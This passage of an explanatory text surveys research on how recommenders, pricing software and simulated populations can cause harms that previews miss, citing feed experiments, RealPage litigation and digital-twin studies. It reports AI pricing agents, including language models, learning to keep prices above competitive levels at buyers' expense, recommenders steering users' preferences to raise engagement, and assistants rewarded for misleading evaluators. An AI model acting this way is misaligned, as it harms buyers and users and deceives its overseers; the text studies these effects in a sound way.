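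They found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased interest in its topic and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the click predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. To prevent this, the researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news service. Because they had built the changes in readers into the simulation, the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real news affects people, but it does show that a developer can strengthen such changes without changing the performance measure.

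### Forecasting a shift in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers forecast these changes before releasing a recommender. Their method amounts to a world model with the user's preferences in its state.

1. Collect records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items that users chose.
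2. Train a network to estimate each user's current preferences from that history. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts the estimate into a probability of choosing each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the real choices.
3. Roll out the new recommender. It proposes a list, the user model makes a choice, and both join the history for the next step.
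4. Choose baselines. One assumes that preferences stay as they were at the start. The other, called "natural" shifts, uses the preferences people would develop if the recommender showed them random items.
5. Measure the distance from each baseline.
6. Train a recommender that also has to do well by the baseline preferences, which penalises it for moving users away from them.

For the fifth step, let $x_t$ be the item the user picks at time $t$ under the new recommender, $u_t$ the user's preferences by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences. All three are lists of numbers, and the product of an item and a preference gives the engagement. The distance is

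$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

It is large if people enjoy what they see only because the recommender has changed them.

The experiments used simulated users both to produce the training records and to test the result. These users drifted towards preferences that were convenient given what they expected to see. Their choices were also more predictable under some preferences than others, so a recommender could gain by steering them towards those that made choices more predictable. The table shows total engagement over a session, measured first by users' preferences at each moment and then by the two baselines.

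| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users would have found the items worthless by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. The penalised system had the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximise it. The results for recommenders trained entirely inside the learned user model are more informative. When the researchers tested these on the original simulated users, the penalised one scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36.

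The learned model was less reliable for predicting the results of a single recommender. It estimated the sum for the unpenalised long-run system at 8.91 instead of 6.33, and the system's value by natural preferences at +2.05 instead of −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher, so a reviewer comparing the two would have chosen correctly. A reviewer who saw only the unpenalised system's figures would have wrongly concluded that its items still suited the preferences its users would otherwise have developed.

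Real users would be harder to model, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Their method needs a choice model of how preferences lead to clicks. In the simulation, the method tolerated a somewhat inaccurate choice model, but a real user who clicks on a post in anger may not want more like it. The natural baseline, in which users see random posts, is also only a rough approximation of life without a recommender, where people would hear from friends and read newspapers.

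### Which of a person's preferences count

Even if a reviewer knew for certain that the feed would turn Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist, they would still have to decide whether to serve his current preferences or his later ones. Bob would now want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but after the change he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight rules for making this choice and found a flaw in each.

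| Preferences that count | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Those held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those held at the start | Can lock people into views they would outgrow |
| Those people would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on them |
| Those held at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
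| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All of them, with none worse served than by inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Engagement-driven recommenders that plan ahead come closest to the first rule. The second rule resembles training a chat assistant on ratings collected after a conversation, which can reward the assistant for misleading its evaluators.

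Serving the preferences people start with can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Similarly, if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when he started using a recommender, one that served his initial preferences would pull him back whenever he began to doubt them.

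Under the rule with one correct set of preferences, the correct set could be what Bob would want if he were better informed and thought it over. Many people would probably accept that in Bob's case. But a designer then has to decide what counts as better informed, and a forecast of Bob's clicks doesn't help with that.

Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can look desirable in a different story with the same rewards. Suppose a child hates the first piano lesson and loves every later one. The rewards are again −100 followed by a series of +100s, yet most parents would approve. A reviewer therefore needs to know how Bob's satisfaction changes, which a preview of that satisfaction doesn't show. Krueger and colleagues likewise see no reason to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. To tell those changes from others, a model would have to represent Bob's reasons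 as well as his tastes.

### Engagement and stated wishes

With real users, researchers can at least compare what people engage with and what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets of posts.

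Compared with the recent posts, those in the engagement ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. Users wanted to see the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted to see the ranked political posts less, by 0.18.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests how such a gap could grow on X (formerly Twitter). The feed amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. Democrats reply to argue, and the algorithm learns from their replies to show them more such posts. The study covered 715 American users, according to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). Its findings are consistent with this loop, but it didn't test the loop causally. If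 the loop is real, a user model that treats replies as a sign of liking would be wrong about these users from the start.

Asking people what they want helps, but it can make the hostility in their feeds more one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by what the user said they wanted, which made the feed less angry and less hostile. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

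Platforms already use what users say they want to some extent. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can help keep users. Rankings still depend mainly on engagement, partly because survey answers are scarce and partly because advertising income depends on how much time people spend on the platform.

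### Experiments on live feeds

To find out whether a feed changes attitudes, researchers have to alter it for some people and not for others. Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Participants typically rate their warmth towards these supporters on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder posts on X for 1,256 Americans in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, some participants saw 91% fewer of these posts than a control group, and others saw more. Warmth towards the other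 party rose by 2.1 degrees among participants who saw fewer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) and fell by 2.5 degrees among those who saw more (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in affective polarization in the United States. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X.

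A longer experiment found a smaller effect on polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added reliable news. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 degrees, and reduced a broader index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

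By the formula from the ambulance example, detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations with one survey per person would take about 22,000 people in each group. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they could compare people's answers with their earlier ones. Polarization was one of ten planned outcomes, and the effect on it was significant only at the 5% level, which would be weak evidence by itself. The result is more convincing because it agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues.

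Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner Meta around the 2020 election, found no such effects. Researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. People saw different content, but their polarization and political attitudes didn't measurably change.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.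 Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users generally keep the accounts they follow when they return to a chronological feed. People who had switched to the algorithm had 28% more posts by such activists in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. This could explain Meta's null results, since nearly everyone in those studies would already have had years of exposure to an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from others in ways they couldn't measure.

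This means that a model of users must include the accounts each person follows in its state, and that switching a recommender off doesn't return people to how they would be if they had never used it. A preview that measured the recommender's effect by switching it off would show almost no effect, while one that started with people new to the algorithm would show a political shift.

X took no part in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. In a commentary summarised in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen note that researchers usually need a company's collaboration to test its platform's features, and rarely get it. Browser extensions let researchers run tests without the company, but they don't cover phones, where most people use social media. The platforms can test rankings on all their users. Twitter's internal experiments showed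 that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

### From samples of users to a whole public

A model could learn from these experiments to forecast how a new ranking would change users' attitudes. A product manager deciding whether to approve the ranking could see a preview stating that, after a week, users' warmth towards the other party will probably fall by between 0 and 5 degrees. The company could check this forecast with a survey.

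It would still describe individual users in a world where everyone else's feed stayed the same. Let $T_i$ be 1 if user $i$ gets the new ranking and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the share of all users who get it. In a simple model, the change in a user's attitude is

$$a\,T_i + b\,q$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the user's own feed, and $b$ is the effect of living among people whose feeds have changed. An experiment compares users with and without the new ranking at the same $q$, so $b\,q$ cancels and only $a$ remains. Releasing the ranking to everyone changes attitudes by $a + b$. If $a$ narrows the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees and $b$ widens it by 3, the ranking would pass its trial, but releasing it to everyone would widen the gap by 1.5 degrees.

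The sign of $b$ is unknown. Stray and colleagues expect it to strengthen the benefit, because less polarized users share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would adapt to a feed that rewards constructive posts. With engagement ranking, the same process could do harm. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes what everyone can read. Even people who have never used the ranked feed would encounter those messages.

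Controlled experiments can capture a little of this feedback. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studied how a ranking and its audience change each other over time, and found that personalization combined with rewards for engagement increased polarization. But such an experiment doesn't include newspapers that rewrite their headlines or parties that choose different candidates.

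To estimate $b$ for a real public, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities, leave it unchanged for others, and follow both for years. It could compare a few dozen such groups at most, and they would also differ in their elections, wars and television channels. More users wouldn't help, because a hundred million people who share one public debate provide only one observation of how that debate changed.

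## Pricing software and the cost to buyers

A seller's profit depends on what its rivals charge, so software that sets prices has to include some assumption about rivals' prices. It can leave out what buyers lose when all the prices rise together, because that loss doesn't reduce any seller's profit. The loss also depends on what several sellers do, so a prediction of the effects of one seller's decision can't include all of it.

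### Two shops

Suppose shops A and B sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. The example uses the demand formula with which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pricing agents. At prices $p_A$ and $p_B$, shop A sells

$$q_A = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_A)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_A)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_B)/0.25} + 1}$$

units per period. The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. If each shop picks its best price given the other's, both end up at 1.47, the competitive price. An owner of both shops would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. The last column shows how much worse off buyers are than at competitive prices, counting both what they overpay and the purchases they give up.

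| Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 1.92 | 1.47 | 12 | 37 | 13 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 39 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 | 26 |

Suppose both shops charge 1.92, and A's software evaluates a cut to 1.66. If its model holds B's price fixed, it predicts a rise in profit from 34 to 41, so A cuts. B's software then makes the same calculation, and the cuts continue until both prices are close to 1.47.

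Suppose A's model predicts that B will retaliate and both shops will charge 1.47 for a while. The cut gains A 7 once, then costs it 12 in every period of the price war. Even one period of losses outweighs the gain, so A stays at 1.92. The better model of the rival leaves buyers 39 worse off in every period. With either model, the preview shows only A's profit. Anyone with the two prices and the demand formula could calculate the buyers' loss, but A has no reason to calculate it.

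### Programs that learned to retaliate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which needs no world model. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from every available price, for each pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 pairs and 3,375 entries in the table. The programs began with random prices, experimented less and less, and couldn't communicate. Each was rewarded only for its own profit.

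Calvano and colleagues measured excess profit as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ its profit at competitive prices and $\pi^M$ its profit under monopoly. So 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. In the main experiment $\Delta$ was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

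To check whether the high prices came from poor learning, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it. Programs that gave little weight to later profits priced much more competitively. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, $\Delta$ was only 16%. The longer horizon benefited the operator and harmed other people, as it did with recommenders that plan ahead.

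The main objection is that learning took too long. In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,000 years at one price change a day. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the time scale an open question. The result also depends on the type of program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning methods against one another in a market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers. Of the 21 pairings without one particular method, 20 ended at or near the competitive price.

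### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, each of two agents saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and the agents could communicate only through prices. GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods.

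Small differences in wording changed the agents' prices. Agents told again to avoid anything that undermined profitability charged more, and wrote more often about avoiding price wars, than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones made almost no difference (an average price of 1.685 instead of 1.689), although a shorter horizon had lowered prices among the Q-learning programs.

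In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, a $\Delta$ of 43%. Profit was well below the monopoly level, but buyers still paid more than they would have under competition.

A written preview might not warn a shopkeeper. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't. Neighboring shopkeepers could each ask this question, get this answer and use the software in good faith.

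Later work shows that the outcome depends heavily on how firms set up the agents. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price every period and saw the full history of rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the problem.

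It is unclear whether a warning in the prompt helps. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that it lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that an instruction against collusion pushed prices below that level, almost to cost. It also found that differences between agents usually weaken collusion, though a larger model can set a high price that a smaller one follows.

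Sellers can also harm buyers without matching each other's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market among themselves without communicating. It also cites a study in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, the programs that buy on a customer's behalf.

### German petrol stations

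Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely announce that they use pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They looked for structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes) in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station adjusts its price. Most of the breaks came around the time the software spread.

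Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, their profits may already have been changing. The study therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a brand-wide decision depends less on conditions at any one station.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated the average increase for these stations at 9%. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. The published abstract reports the same pattern without percentages, and adds that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

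A station with no competitor gained nothing from the pricing software, so better forecasts of demand alone can't easily explain the increase. But adoption of the software is inferred, and nobody outside the companies knows what the programs had learned. If such programs need a year to learn how a rival reacts, a three-month trial would show no harm even if both stations took part.

### RealPage and American rents

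RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The newest product uses three learned models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and the other two predict whether a current tenant will renew. The software combines these predictions with other data to recommend a rent. The renewal models predict whether a tenant will leave, but not what a higher rent costs a tenant who stays.

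The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and use the software to align their rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. They also alleged that some of the software's built-in rules overrode its models in ways that tended to raise rents.

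The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a White House analysis, estimated that the software cost tenants in buildings that used it an average of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Those figures imply about 4.5 million flats.

The estimate compares the rents that landlords would choose as a group with those they would choose independently. An independent landlord who raises the rent loses tenants to the building across the street. If both buildings raise rents together, fewer tenants leave. With a monthly cost of $c$ per flat, and a loss of $\varepsilon$ percent of tenants for each 1% rise in rent, the most profitable rent is

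$$p = c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}$$

Suppose $c$ is \$1,400. If an independent landlord would lose 6% of tenants after a 1% rent increase, the best rent is \$1,680. If the group would lose only 5%, the best rent is \$1,750. In this invented example, a modest difference in tenants' options raises the rent by \$70.

The council treated its total as a lower bound because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. However, it assumed that the observed rents reflected coordination, based on earlier research that found evidence of this. It also used data for whole metropolitan areas, so it couldn't estimate the cost for a particular building.

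RealPage complained that the Council of Economic Advisers had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the company's side has spoken of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software. There is also a serious argument that, coordination aside, such software might make the market work better by following demand closely. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) measures only the effect of coordination. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that the software can lower rents in a downturn.

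In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement with the Justice Department. When recommending a rent, its software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public data. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' confidential data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases, but the existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. WSOC-TV reports that a judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in 2026 and that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. A group of states says the deal doesn't end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

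New York and California passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. New York's law bars landlords from using software that coordinates rents, and California's restricts shared pricing algorithms in all industries.

Tenants also sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators of apartments. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The settlements cover leases over seven years but amount to less than a tenth of the council's estimate for 2023 alone. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

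### When every copy does the same

In the German markets with two stations, a preview of one station adopting pricing software would correctly have shown no change in margins if the other still set prices by hand. A preview of both adopting it would have shown a 28% increase.

Adding up separate previews still understates the loss to buyers. In the two-shop example, buyers lose 13 when one shop alone raises its price from 1.47 to 1.92. Doubling that gives 26, but buyers lose 39 when both shops raise their prices. The extra 13 arises because buyers can no longer switch to a cheaper shop. A risk threshold applied to each price change separately would miss this extra loss too. Empty robotaxi miles, by contrast, can at least be counted car by car.

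A preview should therefore also show what happens if every copy does the same thing. Let $L(k)$ be the buyers' loss when $k$ of $n$ sellers follow a recommendation. A reviewer needs $L(n) - L(0)$ as well as $L(1) - L(0)$. If only some sellers are likely to follow it, the reviewer also needs the values in between, since the loss may stay near zero until most of them do.

The answer is most useful to the company that supplies the software. A landlord decides about one building, but a supplier that changes a pricing rule for 4.5 million flats causes the whole effect with one decision. Shops that independently buy the same language model are in a harder position, because none of them knows how many others have bought it.

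### Harms too small to notice

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) that tiny effects on many people can matter morally. His argument counts against the view that a landlord whose own contribution is negligible does nothing wrong. In his best-known example, retold by the New Statesman, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer turns up the pain of every victim by an amount too small to feel, yet by the end all the victims are in agony.

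Parfit also thought it was a mistake to count only the effects of one's own act. This mistake matters when more people take part than are needed to cause the harm. Suppose a town has four landlords, and rents rise by $70 a month if at least three of them use the same pricing software. If all four use it, any one of them could stop without lowering the rents. Each could truthfully claim to make no difference, although together they cost every tenant $70 a month.

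Parfit (1988), in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, withdrew his own claim about joint effects, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now believed that we never need to appeal to what we do together to judge an act by its consequences. On this view, the torturers' tiny contributions still count as a reason against their acts, but the fourth landlord's case becomes harder.

A reviewer at the software supplier doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the supplier's own act raises all the rents and so the whole loss counts on either view. For the individual landlord, the two views can lead to different verdicts. A preview that showed both the landlord's own effect and the joint effect would at least make the disagreement visible.

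### A market model for the regulator

A regulator could model the whole market, with every seller's prices and the buyers' loss in the model's state. The Council of Economic Advisers' calculation is a simple version. It compares two ways of setting rents across a metropolitan area, which no single landlord's forecast does. But it assumes that landlords are coordinating, so it can't establish that they are. A study like the German one can provide evidence of coordination, though only after buyers have paid the higher prices.

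A regulator could look for the harm earlier by requiring suppliers to submit their software for testing in a simulated market. The regulator would run copies against one another, then against different programs, and report what buyers pay in each case. In the example of the two shops, this test would reveal the loss of 39. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest that the regulator would have to test the software as firms use it, with the same memory and frequency of price changes. The test would also need realistic buyers, which is a problem for simulated economies in general.

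For rents, the regulator would need to know what each landlord charges and which software they use. The Roosevelt Institute has proposed a public registry of landlords and rental data, and a ban on rent-setting systems that use competitors' confidential data. A registry would help tenants and researchers, but publishing current rents in detail could also help landlords coordinate, because RealPage's settlement allows its software to use public data, and the language models in the experiments kept prices high just by watching their rivals' prices. It would be safer for the regulator to keep recent data confidential and publish only older figures or averages.

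The forecast would also have to affect what sellers do. In Garra's experiments, the agents' prices came close to the competitive level when a simulated regulator subtracted expected damages from their profits. A new competitor that set random prices lowered them further. In the two-shop example, each shop gains 12 per period by charging 1.92 instead of 1.47, so an expected penalty of more than 12 per period would make the higher price unprofitable. Each shop's preview would then include a cost for overcharging, even if its model still contained nothing about buyers.

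## Simulated populations and economies

If a model's state leaves people out, the obvious remedy is to add them, together with their markets and institutions. A regulator testing pricing software in a simulated market needs simulated buyers who react much as real ones would. A city forecasting induced demand needs simulated travellers, and a platform predicting how a new ranking will affect public debate needs simulated citizens. Some researchers build these populations by specifying what people want and letting programs learn how to get it. Others prompt language models to act as people.

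### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated economy and trained a program to tax it. Four or ten workers moved around a grid. They could collect wood and stone, trade these for coins, and build houses, which earned more coins. Some workers earned more per house than others. At the start of every tax year, the program set a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares.

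A worker's well-being depended on only two quantities:

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1 - \eta} - L$$

Here $C$ is the worker's coins, $L$ is the total effort so far, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their value.

The workers learned how to respond to taxes instead of following fixed rules. Early in training, Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced a penalty for effort and then random tax rates, so that the workers learned to cope with many tax systems. The tax program started learning only after that, with social welfare as its reward, while the workers kept adapting to it.

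The main comparison was with a tax based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In an economy with four workers, one measure of welfare was over 8% higher under the learned tax than under the Saez tax, and another, equality multiplied by productivity, was over 12% higher. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

In the simulation, a tax increase also affected workers who didn't pay it. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it treats people's reactions as independent. High earners also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, though nobody had programmed them to.

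This is a good example of what a wider state can show, but it is still very narrow. The workers couldn't retrain, emigrate, fall ill, vote or look after a child. They also had no opinions about one another, so a tax that made neighbours resent each other would have looked harmless. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), repeats the warning.

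### Language models in place of people

The simplest way to make a language model stand in for a person is to give it a description, or persona, and ask it a question. Questioning a thousand personas simulates a survey. For longer simulations, the model also needs a memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Generative Agents, a simulated town in which Park and colleagues placed 25 characters. The software records everything a character experiences, retrieves what is currently relevant, periodically draws general conclusions from the record (reflection), and makes plans. Without retrieval and reflection, the characters stop behaving coherently within hours of simulated time.

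Larger simulations can include people a street video would overlook. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation for emergency planners of a graduation ceremony with about 13,000 people in a stadium. Most students bring family or friends, and every person has an accessibility setting that affects how they move. A blocked exit could therefore delay a simulated wheelchair user more than anyone else.

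*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to income tax. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played 100 workers with skills and personas based on US census data. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy of the model set the tax rates.

In one version of the simulation, the learned tax raised social welfare by 93% compared with the actual US rates. A tax found by searching systematically around the learned one raised it by 114%. These gains aren't directly comparable with the AI Economist's 8%, because the baselines and definitions of well-being differ. Here the language model played each persona, such as an entrepreneur, and judged whether that persona would be satisfied with the tax. A tax rate that was off by one bracket could halve a dissatisfied worker's well-being,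 so the 93% partly reflects how often the model judged its personas to be satisfied.

The workers have richer biographies than those in the AI Economist but fewer choices. They decide only how many hours to work, and can't trade or learn a new skill. Some prompts specified whether they should work more or less, so their adaptation is weak evidence of how real people respond to taxes.

When Karten and colleagues let simulated workers elect whoever set the taxes, a social harm appeared that nobody had programmed. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. This is a plausible outcome of majority rule, but language models' training data contains many such stories, and the simulation may be reproducing them. One would have to check the simulated people against real ones to know whether the same thing would happen in a particular town.

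### Averages, individuals and effects

A simulated population can match the average answer of a real one, or the answers of particular people, or the effect of a new policy on those answers. A preview needs the effect, since a harm is a difference from the baseline. Let $y_0$ be the real outcome without the policy and $y_1$ the outcome with it, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the simulation's errors in the two cases. The simulated effect is then

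$$(y_1 + e_1) - (y_0 + e_0) = (y_1 - y_0) + (e_1 - e_0)$$

Suppose 40% of a city's residents take the bus, and a higher fare would reduce this to 30%. A simulation that predicts 50% before the increase and 40% after it gets both figures wrong but the size of the drop right. One that predicts 40% and 38% is right about the present but misses four fifths of the drop.

#### Matching people to their twins

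A "digital twin" is a simulated copy of a particular person. In 2024 Park and colleagues built over 1,000 of them from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the twins scored 85% accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people gave the same answer again 80% of the time and the twins matched them 68% of the time, the score would be 85%. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews had already revealed about the survey answers.

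Peng and colleagues ran a larger test. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. The table compares the twins with simpler stand-ins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, with distance measured as a share of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had stand-ins that did too.

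| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points higher than the 63% that random answers get. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues also tried newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement.

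The twins' average answers were not much better, typically differing from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from asking only about ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce this error, because they all share the same language model and its errors.

The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than those of the people they simulated, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used the twins to test whether its new AI product would bother anyone might therefore get a falsely reassuring result. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

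#### Missing extremes

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than those of the real people. This is a serious problem for forecasts of harm, because harm often falls on people far from the average. Suppose a new fee causes hardship to anyone whose cost of adapting is more than two standard deviations above average. If these costs follow a normal distribution, the fee would cause hardship to 2.3% of people, or 23,000 in a city of a million. A simulated population of the same size, with 60% of the real standard deviation, would show hardship for only about 430 people.

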